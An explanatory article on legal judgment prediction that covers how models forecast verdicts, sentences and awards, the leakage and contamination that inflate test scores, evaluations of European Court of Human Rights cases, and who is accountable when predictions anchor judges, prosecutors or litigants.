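# Legal judgment prediction and accountability for its effects on people's assets and status

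## What legal judgment prediction is and how its outputs reach people

Legal judgment prediction uses software to estimate how a court will decide a case, usually from a written description of the facts. Attempts go back to the 1950s, when scholars fitted a statistical model to 14 US Supreme Court decisions on the right to a lawyer and tested it on 14 more, according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022). Researchers now train models on millions of Chinese criminal judgments and on smaller collections from the European Court of Human Rights, India's Supreme Court and the UK's employment tribunals.

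The software produces an advisory output, which is a prediction or recommendation for someone who keeps the formal power to decide. That person may be a judge, a prosecutor, a lawyer, an insurer or one of the parties. The affected person, whose assets or status the decision changes, may never see the output. Status means legal and social standing: liberty, criminal record, family or immigration status, and reputation.

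### One case, four predictions

In an invented case, a man in Hunan, a province in southern China, tells a farmer that a parked excavator belongs to him, sells it to her for 60,000 yuan and disappears. The police arrest him two months later. He confesses and repays the money, and the farmer writes to the court that she forgives him.

The software receives that paragraph and returns the applicable article (Article 266 of China's Criminal Law), the charge (fraud), the prison term (three years) and a fine (say, 10,000 yuan). The first three are the field's standard subtasks. Some definitions add the fine, including one that Eliot (2020) quotes while reviewing the literature in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*.

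The prison term is the hard part to predict, as a real case similar to the invented one shows. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hunan man who took 50,000 yuan for timber he did not own. Article 266 allows up to three years for a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. Provincial guidance, rather than the article, sets the threshold for "huge", and in Hunan 50,000 yuan meets it. The court gave him three years, the bottom of the higher range, because he had confessed and the victim had forgiven him. An older prediction system found the right article but missed the provincial guidance and suggested one to two years, at least a year less than the actual sentence.

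In civil cases, the task is to predict who wins and how much. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) sorted 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal into wins, losses and other results. It predicted the result of each claim separately, since one judgment may uphold a complaint about unpaid wages and reject another about discrimination.

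Predicting how much a court will award is harder than predicting who will win. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what the European Court of Human Rights awards for suffering and humiliation, for which there is no published formula. Their best model was off by about €9,900 per case on average. Always guessing the median of past awards would have been off by about €11,000, so the model's error was 10.2 per cent smaller. Some errors were far larger. In a case with 195 applicants, the court awarded €7,500 in total and one language model predicted €1.5 million, apparently because it multiplied a plausible sum by the number of applicants.

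### How a model learns, and how researchers score it

Developers train legal judgment prediction models on archives of past judgments. They split each judgment into the facts, which are the model's input, and the result, which the model is trained to predict. CAIL2018, a widely used Chinese collection, holds about 2.7 million criminal cases labelled with 183 articles of law and 202 charges. The simplest models count words or short phrases and give each one a weight for or against each possible result. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded results as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on cases they left out of the training.

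The model learns a set of associations this way. In one of Watson and colleagues' models, the phrase "claimant failed to" counts strongly towards a loss. The phrase comes from the tribunal's own account, written after the decision, and appears in no rule of employment law. A model that relies on it is partly doing outcome categorisation (sorting finished judgments by their result), while a litigant would need outcome forecasting (predicting the result from material that existed before the decision).

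More elaborate models use neural networks that take word order and context into account. Some chain the subtasks in the order a judge would follow, predicting first the article, then the charge, then the term. Cui and colleagues report accuracy above 96 per cent for articles and charges on CAIL2018, and about 60 per cent for prison terms.

Accuracy alone can mislead, so researchers usually add the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls as missed cases and false alarms increase. Suppose 100 employees bring claims and 40 win. If a model predicts 50 wins and 30 of those predictions are right, it has missed 10 wins and raised 20 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of about 0.67.

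- Precision, the share of predicted wins that were real, is 30/50 = 0.60.
- Recall, the share of real wins that the model found, is 30/40 = 0.75.
- F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.45 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

A model that always predicts "loss" would be right in 60 cases out of 100, but its F1 score for wins would be 0. Researchers average the F1 scores for all the categories to get the macro-F1. In the earlier example, the F1 for losses is 0.73, so the macro-F1 is 0.70. Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely in practice. Chen and colleagues' own system assigned 46 per cent of CAIL2018 cases to the correct one of ten prison-term bands, but its macro-F1 was only 0.29 because it did much worse on some bands than on others.

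Neither number reflects how serious an error's consequences are. A wrong prediction about £300 of holiday pay counts the same as one about a career-ending dismissal.

### What language models changed

Older classifiers must be trained on labelled judgments from a particular court and can only output a label from a fixed list. A large language model is instead trained on vast amounts of general text to generate more text. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) describes how the same model can classify, rank or write out legal reasoning without further training for the task. A user types in the facts and receives a result with reasons.

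Language models have clearly made prediction more convenient, but the gain in accuracy is less clear. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, for the prison term, it predicted the correct band in 11 per cent of CAIL2018 cases, compared with 42 per cent for a classifier built on word counts. The system that reached 46 per cent was the same small model after training for the task, with access to statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines. On the UK employment claims, Watson and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.62 for trained classifiers, 0.47 to 0.54 for a prompted language model and about 0.51 for legal experts who saw the same short summaries. These results apply to particular models and prompts, and stronger models may well close the gap. In Pu and colleagues' tests, though, larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones at predicting sums of money.

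Language models bring two complications that word-counting classifiers lack. First, a model may have memorised the judgment it is asked to predict. This happened in early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of freedom-of-expression cases, especially with famous judgments. Second, it can be unclear whether a model is predicting the legally correct answer or what judges would actually decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the file differed in whether precedent favoured the defendant and in whether he came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Sympathy swayed the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent. Its answers would therefore have suited someone who wanted the legally correct outcome, but would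 have misled someone trying to predict those judges' decisions where they departed from the law.

### A court's decision and a defendant's conduct

Judges also receive risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will, for example, miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) treats these separately from predictions of court decisions. The two go wrong in different ways, though they can look alike to a judge because both arrive as short advice about the defendant.

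An outcome prediction is correct when it matches the court's ruling, so it can be accurate and still repeat an injustice. If a district's courts have long punished migrants more harshly, an accurate model will predict harsher sentences for migrants. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their test as a measure of fit to the court's past practice, which need not be just.

Analysts can check a risk score's prediction of whether a defendant will return to court only if the judge releases him, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the selective label problem. Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption fails if judges detained them for reasons that never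 reached the record, and *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of estimating these outcomes rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

This difference affects how people can challenge a prediction. A convict who suspects that a prediction increased his sentence can at least compare it with sentences in similar cases, but a man jailed because of a mistaken risk score cannot prove the score wrong by his behaviour while he is detained.

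### Four routes from an output to a person

Legal scholar Pauline McBride calls legal technologies "engines of influence" when they have no authority of their own but still shape how judges rule, what lawyers advise and what citizens do. McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* relies mostly on argument and includes little measurement of how large this influence is, though the routes it takes are easy to trace.

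The shortest route runs through a judge. In the excavator case, the judge reads the prediction of "three years" before deciding on a sentence, and the defendant's liberty, money and criminal record are at stake. Chen and colleagues write that predictions of charges and applicable law articles already assist judges in practice. In a family court, a prediction might affect where a child lives. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) examines whether the parents' gender changes the shared-parenting arrangements that language models propose under Czech law. Software can also affect people well before judgment. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a system that sorts new filings by complexity may send a case into the wrong procedure and so affect the parties' rights.

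Predictions also reach people through prosecutors who negotiate pleas. If the system predicts a three-year sentence, an offer of two and a half years looks generous, regardless of what a court would have imposed. A defendant who accepts stands to lose his liberty and clean record, and gives up a trial that might have tested the evidence. The judge who later approves the deal may see only the agreed sentence.

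Lawyers and insurers form the third. For example, when an injured cyclist claims compensation, the insurer's software might predict a low award, and the insurer bases its first offer on that prediction. The claim can settle without a court ever seeing the prediction. Mainly money is at stake, and for a small business perhaps its survival. Pu and colleagues list "settlement anchoring" among the uses for which their work is not intended. Eliot worries that a side that can afford good prediction tools will have an advantage when bargaining against one that cannot. It is hard to tell how common this already is. Lex Machina, which helps lawyers predict litigation outcomes, has been in business since 2010, but McBride found very few commercial products that offer judgment prediction as a service.

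The last route needs no professional. A tenant or a dismissed worker describes the dispute to a chatbot, reads that the chances are poor and drops the claim. A defendant reads that conviction is likely and pleads guilty. Anything the law protects may be at stake, such as wages, a home or the right to stay in a country. People relied on online help before chatbots existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2019 US survey in which 31 per cent turned to the internet for legal advice and 29 per cent to lawyers. Hu and colleagues stress that such users often lack the expertise to check what they read. If nobody files a claim, there is no judgment to show that a discouraging prediction was wrong, so the error goes uncorrected, much like the mistaken risk score of a man in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem of missing outcomes wherever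 an earlier decision screens people out.

Kapoor and colleagues accept a well-tested system that alerts a lawyer to common errors in a brief, because the lawyer can ignore it, but they reject any system that gives a decision-maker a final recommendation. McBride's argument weakens this distinction, because a judge can also ignore a suggestion and may still be influenced by reading it.

### Who answers when a human decides

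Two ways this happens are what psychologists call anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of the first number a person sees on their later judgment, even when they mean to think independently. An anchored judge may work hard on a case and still land too close to that number. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

Suppose the judge in the excavator case would have given two years unaided, but sees a prediction of three years and settles on two and a half. Assume for now that the case is in a province where the law allows all three sentences. Someone should be able to answer for the extra six months. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain an outcome, can be challenged on it and bears consequences if it was wrong. The counterpart for the defendant is contestability, which means he can in practice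 learn that the output existed, examine it and dispute it.

No one ends up accountable for the six months, although each party can give an answer that is true but incomplete. The judge signed the judgment and is the obvious person to hold accountable, but may not know that the number mattered. The judge's written reasons will mention the confession and the repayment, and may leave out the screen. An appeal court will find a lawful sentence with sensible reasons. The company that built the software can reply that it only offered advice, and the court administration that bought it can point to good test results.

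Kapoor and colleagues describe this pattern among vendors of predictive tools, who advertise full automation but, when a tool performs badly, cite fine print warning that nobody should use it on its own. They write that responsibility ends up "spread thinly across multiple stakeholders", and that vendors block challenges by claiming the tool's logic as a trade secret. McBride considers an earlier stage, when engineers, funders and legal publishers choose the training data and the measures of success. Hu and colleagues add the risk that judges follow AI advice selectively. A judge who accepts the output only when it suits an existing inclination can appear objective without giving anything up.

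Judges have always relied on other people's work, such as expert evidence and probation reports, and are still considered responsible for their decisions. Legal judgment prediction is comparable if its output is treated in the same way. An expert's report goes into the file, and the defence can question the expert. If the output stays on the judge's screen, the defence cannot question it. Ariai, Mackenzie and Demartini (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain*, call for legal AI to meet strict standards of accuracy, fairness and transparency because of its potential impact on clients' lives and rights, but a system could meet the first two standards and still leave the defendant with no one to question about its output.

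### When predictions enter the record

The two-and-a-half-year sentence goes into the archive, and the next version of the model is trained on it. Eliot describes the worry as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which courts choose an outcome because someone predicted it. He offers no measurement of this effect, but simple arithmetic shows when it would matter.

Without a model, judges might give 24 months for a certain kind of fraud. If a model consistently overshoots by 6 months, it predicts 30, and judges who move halfway from 24 towards the prediction give 27. The next model is trained on those sentences, overshoots again and predicts 33, so judges give 28.5. Over further rounds, the sentences rise towards 30 months and level off. In general, if judges move a fraction *w* of the way towards the prediction and the model overshoots by *b* months, the lasting shift is *wb*/(1 − *w*). The shift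 equals the model's error when *w* is one half, and is nine times the error when *w* is nine tenths.

How far sentences drift depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model keeps making the same mistake. If the next version corrected it, the effect would halve with every round. The second is that judges continue to believe, independently of the model, that 24 months is right. This is doubtful, because judges also learn from recent sentences and try to be consistent with them. If their starting point follows the latest average, sentences rise by 3 months every round, and nothing in the loop stops the increase.

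Meanwhile the model's test scores improve. Its prediction of 30 months was 6 months off before any judge saw its output, and only 3 months off once judges had moved to 27. Although the software is no better than before, an evaluator who compares its predictions with new judgments will report that its error has halved. To separate skill from influence, the evaluator would need to know which judges saw an output before they ruled, and a court cannot provide that information later if it keeps no record.

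## The European Court of Human Rights studies: high scores and real forecasts

Test scores can mislead even when no judge has seen a prediction. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court publishes its judgments online under standard headings, so software can process them easily. Researchers usually try to predict whether the Court found a violation.

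### The 2016 study

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a classifier on the frequency of short word sequences in 584 judgments on torture, fair trials and private life, half of which had found a violation. The classifier was right 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The researchers hoped that such software could assess new complaints, but they had no access to any. They used published judgments instead, leaving out the part that announces the result, and wrote that more evidence was needed that judgments could stand in for complaints. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reported their suggestion that a system like this could pick out likely violations and shorten the Court's delays, although the study had not tested it on any new complaints.

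The facts section predicted the result better than any other part of the judgment. Aletras and colleagues linked this to legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case. A simpler explanation is that the facts section predicts the result because it was written with the result in mind.

The database also leaves out most applications that the Court rejected without judging the merits, which is the most common way to lose. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Because it published few of the rejections, a model trained on the database learns mostly from the small minority of applications that reached a judgment.

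Scores rose as researchers adopted neural networks. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) cites one paper that reported 98 per cent accuracy for the Strasbourg court and another that reported 99 per cent for French courts.

### Who writes the facts, and when

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that court staff draft the facts section during the proceedings but finalise it only after the judges have decided. By then it differs from anything the applicant could have written at the start, because each side has answered the other's account and the judges have settled any disputes that mattered. The judges have also decided which legal rules apply, and so which facts are worth including.

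Suppose a prisoner complains that guards beat him and that his letters disappeared, and the government replies that his bruises came from a fall. If the Court believes him about the beating, the facts section of its judgment may describe the medical report on his bruises at length and barely mention the letters. If it believes the government, the section may focus on the doctor's prompt visits. A model trained on thousands of judgments can learn that long descriptions of bruises tend to go with violations, even though the facts section doesn't state the result.

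Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might tailor its account of the facts to the outcome, but gave three reasons to think the problem was limited. The Court usually relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute the facts. These reasons are a fair answer to the charge that judges slant the facts, but they do less to rule out leakage, which occurs when a model's input contains information about the answer it is supposed to predict. Leakage can occur even when judges are honest, because leaving out irrelevant details reveals which details turned out to be relevant.

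### The same cases before and after judgment

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues measured the difference. The Court asks the government concerned to respond to roughly 15 to 20 per cent of applications. It publishes a document for each of these "communicated cases", often years before the judgment, with questions for the government and a summary of the applicant's account.

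The researchers matched communicated cases, which are published before the judgment, to the judgments that followed. They trained one set of models on the facts sections of judgments and another on the communicated cases, then tested both on the same disputes. For cases decided in 2019, a neural network called H-BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the facts sections and 0.64 on the communicated cases.

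| Year of decision | H-BERT, facts from judgments | H-BERT, earlier documents | Word-sequence model, facts from judgments | Word-sequence model, earlier documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The 2019 gap is the widest of the five years. In each of the three years before, the gap between H-BERT's scores was 0.16 to 0.18. In 2020 it disappeared because the scores on judgment facts fell sharply. The researchers checked for changes in case length, vocabulary and the states involved, but found no explanation. Real forecasts scored between 0.60 and 0.67 every year with either model. H-BERT outscored the simpler model only when the input came from finished judgments, and not in 2020.

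Leakage may not explain the whole gap. The facts sections were slightly longer than the earlier documents, but trimming them to the same length did not lower the word-sequence model's scores overall. A more serious difference is that a communicated case gives only the applicant's side. Watson and colleagues note that a model may do worse on early documents because they lack legitimate information as well as clues to the result. The distinction doesn't matter in practice to someone who needs a forecast, since both are missing when the forecast has to be made.

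### What each figure would tell an applicant

Suppose the Court has communicated the prisoner's case to the government, which offers him money to settle. He runs the Court's summary through H-BERT, and it predicts "no violation".

In the 2019 test, the Court found a violation in 311 of 540 cases, so an applicant who knew nothing else would put his chances at 58 per cent. The precision and recall that Medvedeva and colleagues report imply that H-BERT forecast "no violation" in about 270 of the 540 cases, and that applicants won about 115 of these. An applicant who receives that forecast therefore has about a 43 per cent chance of winning. If he expects €10,000 for a win, and ignores delay, legal costs and the value of a public finding, he should refuse any settlement offer below about €4,300.

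Now suppose he has read only that the model scores 0.92. On facts from judgments, a "no violation" label was wrong about one time in ten, so he would value his claim at €1,000 and might gladly accept €1,500. The mistake would cost him most of his claim's value, although every published number was correct.

The 0.92 does not measure his prospects, because the text it depends on will not exist until his case has been decided. The 0.64 does apply to him, but only because his case has reached the stage where a summary is available. Medvedeva and McBride point out that someone still deciding whether to apply to the Court has no such summary to enter.

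An overall score can also hide which kind of error a model makes. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) separated claims that succeed from claims that fail. A standard neural model had an F1 of 0.75 for the successes and 0.10 for the failures, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to turn down a settlement.

### Three tasks and 171 papers

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols had already proposed separate names for the tasks that researchers call prediction, in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023). Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that contains it. Watson and colleagues did this with a language model, which extracted the results of 32,030 employment claims from tribunal judgments and saved months of reading. Outcome categorisation means sorting finished judgments, which can help scholars see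 which facts tend to go with which results. Outcome forecasting is the only one of the three tasks that relies entirely on material from before the judgment.

Part of the confusion is over the word "prediction". In machine learning, it can mean assigning a label to any item the model was not trained on, even if the answer has been public for years. Lawyers take the word to be about the future. Medvedeva and McBride think the problem is more than vocabulary, because a system that only categorises is of no use to the lawyers and litigants it is supposed to serve.

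A review covered 171 English-language papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. China accounted for 78 of them, and at least 27 dealt with the Strasbourg court. The reviewers checked each paper's description of its data to see whether the input would have been available before judgment. Only 12 papers, or 7 per cent, passed, and 7 of those used text. Three more might have passed, but their data were private.

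The 12 papers reported scores between 56 and 79 per cent. Among the text-based studies, only an earlier Strasbourg study exceeded 70 per cent accuracy, reaching 75. Models using plaintiffs' claims in US class actions reached 67 per cent, and models using complaints in other US civil cases reached 61. The highest score, 79 per cent, came from work on US asylum decisions that included the weather and news trends among its inputs. Such a forecast may be accurate, but an asylum seeker's lawyer could not use it to argue a case in court.

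These percentages are hard to compare because courts differ in how often applicants win. An accuracy of 65 per cent is a small improvement at a court where 58 per cent of applicants win, but a large one where the results split evenly. Medvedeva and McBride warn that their list may be incomplete, but a few missed papers would hardly change the overall picture. The same problem affects results from outside Europe. On CAIL2018, the large Chinese collection, models predicted charges and law articles with over 96 per cent accuracy using facts that researchers had extracted from judgments.

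The review ends with a checklist for developers. They should:

- name the intended user;
- define what the system is for, and at what stage of a case someone would use it;
- check that the test data match what that user would have at that stage;
- decide whether the user needs an explanation, and of what kind;
- identify possible benefits and harms, both to individuals and to the legal system.

The third item would have ruled out most of the papers. Suitable test data for a person thinking of applying to Strasbourg might be the applicant's own account and national court rulings, usually in the national language. A law firm would need a system tested on its own written submissions. The checklist does not require developers to report how often a simple guess would be right, or to say who is accountable if the system fails.

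### Removing the misleading cues

If pre-judgment documents are scarce, researchers can try to clean the judgments instead. Santosh and colleagues first found out what a model was relying on. In their main dataset, 2,600 of about 7,000 training cases were inadmissible applications labelled "no violation". Unlike the others, these documents open with a stock sentence naming the applicant and the applicant's lawyer, and their paragraph numbers are lower because no separate section on procedure comes first.

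A model could exploit both quirks without learning any law. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation, trained models changed their prediction. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the macro-F1 of a model trained with those numbers fell from 0.81 to 0.51.

To remove such cues, they first used simple decision trees to list the words that best predicted the result. One of the authors, an expert on the Court, marked the words with no legal relevance. They then trained the neural network alongside a second component, which tried to recover each cue from the network's internal representation of the case. The cues were the marked words, the length of the text and the state being sued. In simplified form, the network learned to minimise

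*L*(result) − *λL*(cue)

where *L* is the error in predicting each thing and *λ* sets how much the cue matters. The network did best when it predicted the result well and left the second component unable to recover the cue.

Performance hardly changed, with a macro-F1 of 0.82 after all the removals. The overlap between the paragraphs that most influenced the model and those the expert considered relevant rose slightly, from 30 to 34 per cent. Choosing paragraphs at random would have given 28 per cent. On related tasks the best overlap was 46 per cent.

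The steady score could mean that the model had learned to use the legal substance of the cases, or that it had switched to cues nobody had listed. Santosh and colleagues suspect that it had at least partly switched to unlisted cues, and the low overlap supports this. But the comparison covers only a small set of cases, and a second expert might have marked different paragraphs.

Whether a cue is misleading also depends on what the prediction is for. Medvedeva and colleagues left the names of states in their data because some states repeatedly violate particular rights and the judges know which state is being sued. Using the state's name makes sense in a forecast, but it would be improper in advice to a judge, who must not find a violation because the state has a bad record.

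Watson and colleagues are more optimistic about cleaning the data. They listed 200 phrases that seemed to give away the results of UK employment claims. A model trained on those phrases alone had a macro-F1 of 0.56, close to the full model's 0.62. But when they removed the phrases and retrained the full model, it still scored 0.62. They conclude that researchers can audit judgments for leakage rather than discard them, whereas Medvedeva and McBride see little or no value in such datasets for predicting future judgments.

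However, the list was unreliable. A language model had drawn it up, and in a blind check of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with 53 per cent of its labels and a doctoral candidate with 67 per cent. The model labelled "unauthorised deduction from" as a giveaway, but the phrase is part of the ordinary legal name for a claim about wages. Deleting phrases also does not restore facts that the judge left out. An audit can show that a model depends on leaked information, but researchers need to test the model on earlier documents to show that it can forecast.

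### Starting from the evidence

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this gap by predicting the facts first. Its dataset covers 657 Chinese civil cases, with the plaintiff's claims, the evidence each side submitted, the facts the judge found and the result. In one case, a landlord demanded 142,082 yuan from a restaurant that it said was still occupying the premises on 7 July. The restaurant submitted a closure application and a chat record to prove it had left on 31 May. The judge found that it had not left before 7 July and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. Most prediction systems would receive that finding as input, although the parties had only the conflicting evidence before the judge ruled.

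The researchers asked language models to predict whether the court would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. Four general-purpose models averaged 46.7 per cent accuracy when given the evidence alone, 48.2 per cent when also given facts that the model had predicted from the evidence, and 50.5 per cent when given the judge's own facts. Always answering "fully" would have been right for about 39 per cent of claims.

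Predicting the facts first closed 38.5 per cent of the gap in performance between working from the evidence and working from the judges' facts, but this was a gain of only 1.4 percentage points. People would most want help in cases where the defendant had also submitted evidence, and in those cases OpenAI's GPT-4o scored slightly lower with predicted facts (49.4 per cent) than without them (50.9 per cent).

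The order of the evidence also affected the predictions. In a test on disputes with evidence from both sides, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright in 18 per cent of cases when the defendant's evidence came last, close to the true rate of 17 per cent. When the plaintiff's evidence came last, it predicted an outright loss in only 2 per cent. A litigant could therefore get different advice by entering the same documents in a different order.

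The gap in scores between predictions from evidence and predictions from judges' facts is much smaller here than in the Strasbourg experiment, but the language models did poorly even with the judge's facts, so their scores had less room to fall. The evidence lists also came from judgments, where the court had already summarised the evidence. A real plaintiff would start with contracts, photographs and messages that nobody had yet summarised, so the experiment is a step towards forecasting rather than a full test of it.

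### Old judgments in the training data

A newer model did no better on Strasbourg cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom-of-expression judgments. The model received the facts from each judgment, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the Court had cited, far more than an applicant would have. On the 22 cases in the main evaluation, its accuracy was 77 or 82 per cent, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77 per cent, one case fewer than the model's best result.

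The quality of the written reasoning did not help to identify correct predictions. Law students rated the model's analysis as more thorough when it followed an expert's step-by-step instructions (an average of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.95 without them), but its predictions were less accurate (77 per cent, compared with 82 per cent). A dismissed worker or a prisoner who judges a chatbot's forecast by how well it argues would be relying on a poor indicator of accuracy.

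Memorised judgments can also spoil a test of a language model, a problem researchers call contamination. Unlike leakage through the facts section, contamination can occur even if the user enters only the original complaint. Watson and colleagues add that later commentary or rulings that cite the case could reveal the result even if the judgment itself was missing from the training data.

Researchers can check for memorisation by comparing a model's performance on cases from before and after the date when its training data end. In a programming example from Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-4 solved most problems from one competition website that predated its cutoff but failed on later ones. A sharp drop like that strongly suggests memorisation, but the lack of one proves little, because developers may have added newer material during later training.

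The GPT-5.4 study used judgments published from April 2025 onwards, but the model's training data ran to the end of August 2025 and may have included some of them. This would normally raise a score, but GPT-5.4 did barely better than always guessing the same outcome, so memorisation is unlikely to have produced a falsely high score. The study had too few cases to show whether GPT-5.4 has real forecasting skill, and later models may do better. Test sets also go out of date as new models are released, because judgments that were new to one model may be in the next one's training data.

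Medvedeva and McBride recommend the safest design, which is to record forecasts for pending cases and wait for the judgments. This prevents leakage and contamination, though it can take years. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that comes close to this design. The site forecasts Strasbourg decisions from communicated cases and displays its forecasts beside the actual results. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, cautions that these forecasts use only part of what the judges will consider, and that lawyers who rely on them may base their plans on something other than the legal merits.

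### Who answers for an accuracy figure

The prisoner who values his claim at €1,000 has no practical way to discover his mistake, because he sees only a percentage. The researchers know which documents they tested, and a company that sells the model should know which documents its customers will enter. Whoever publishes the figure should therefore answer for what it measures, and whoever uses it to sell a product should answer for whether it applies to the buyer's situation. A lawyer who repeats the figure to a client shares some of that responsibility.

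Aletras and colleagues met much of the first duty by stating that they used judgments as a stand-in for applications. The second duty begins when someone offers a tool to the public. Medvedeva and McBride describe ADELE, an academic project whose website gives predictions to people who enter their claims in Italian or Bulgarian VAT disputes. Its developers had neither trained nor evaluated the system on text like these claims. A good score on judgments would not excuse the developers if a small business dropped a valid claim because of the website's prediction.

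A commercial product can label its forecasts honestly. Solomonic's *Claim Forecast Analysis* states that the company's forecasts come from patterns in past litigation, and that the model does not analyse the pleadings, evidence or merits of the case. A lawyer who reads this can treat the forecast as a starting point and adjust it, but a client who hears only "70 per cent" will probably assume that it describes the case itself. The statement clarifies the company's claim, but does not show that the forecasts are accurate. Customers could judge a seller's accuracy if it published its past forecasts beside the outcomes, as JURI SAYS does.

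## Tests of whether a model deserves trust in legal cases

If a seller published every forecast beside the eventual ruling, customers could see how often the model was right, but not whether it would find a crime where there was none or add months to a sentence because the defendant came from a village. Hu and colleagues' survey of how researchers evaluate legal language models treats accuracy, legal reasoning and trustworthiness separately, because a model can reach a correct result by invalid steps, or reason well and still discriminate. Most tests that go beyond accuracy alter a case and check whether the output changes when, and only when, it should.

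### Models that have seen only convictions

Chinese criminal judges generally divide a crime into four elements: the subject (a person old enough to be held responsible), the object (the interest harmed, such as someone's property), the conduct and the mental state. If one is missing, there is no crime. Suppose the man who sold the excavator had inherited it from an uncle, or honestly thought he had. His conduct looks the same, but without an intention to deceive he has not committed fraud.

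*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether five models that predict criminal charges could recognise a case in which the defendant is innocent. The training data was an obstacle because CAIL2018, the large Chinese collection, contains no innocent defendants. A classifier trained on it divides a total probability of one among the charges on its list, however weak the case, because "no crime" is not on the list. Its probabilities can reflect doubt about whether a defendant committed fraud or theft, but not about whether he committed any crime.

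An and colleagues therefore added the missing "innocent" label. They collected decisions not to prosecute from the Chinese prosecutors' website, and two law students removed those made for reasons other than innocence, such as the suspect's death. This left 462 innocent cases, about half of which went into the training data. A label this rare is still hard to predict. If one training case in 1,000 is innocent, a well-calibrated model will put the chance of innocence at one half only when a description is about 1,000 times as likely in an innocent case as in a guilty one. Innocent people are presumably much more common in a prosecutor's incoming files than in an archive of convictions, so the model's starting probability of innocence would be too low for a prosecutor's use.

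The researchers first tested whether the models picked out the relevant facts. Annotators marked which sentences in 685 cases concerned which element, and a simple classifier then tried to recover those labels from each model's internal representation of the text. The classifier did far better than chance for all five models, but it did slightly better still on language models not trained to predict charges, so the ability seems to come from general language processing. Training on charges also gave the models some shortcuts. One model treated failure to repay money as part of the crime of misappropriating funds, even when the failure came after the investigation had begun and no longer counted.

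Next, the researchers changed facts that determine the correct charge. In China, snatching property becomes robbery if the thief carries a weapon. When the researchers added a knife to 200 snatching cases, BERT, a widely used language model, still predicted snatching in only 14.5 per cent of them. When they added a baton instead, it still predicted snatching in 88 per cent. The legal rule is the same for both weapons, but knives are much more common in the judgments. The researchers also moved fatal traffic accidents to roads closed to the public, where the correct charge is negligent homicide. The models kept the traffic charge in 80 to 98 per cent of these cases.

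Finally, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one of the four elements. A model consistent with the presumption of innocence would then have predicted "no crime". The table shows how often each model still predicted its original charge.

| Model | Accuracy on full descriptions | Subject deleted | Mental state deleted | Object deleted | Conduct deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 83% | 77% | 67% | 64% | 57% |
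| FewShot | 83% | 83% | 75% | 74% | 62% |
| BiLSTM | 82% | 84% | 78% | 69% | 57% |
| BERT | 90% | 92% | 87% | 83% | 70% |
| Lawformer | 91% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 71% |

The models kept the charge in more than half of cases, even with no account of what the defendant had done. The true failure rate may be higher, because the remaining cases include any in which the model switched to a different charge. The two most accurate models also kept the charge most often, so anyone choosing a system by accuracy would have chosen one of the worst at this test.

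Some of these failures are easier to excuse than others. When a judgment omits the defendant's age, the defendant is usually an adult, and a human reader would probably assume so too. But a reader could not fill in the missing conduct with a similar assumption.

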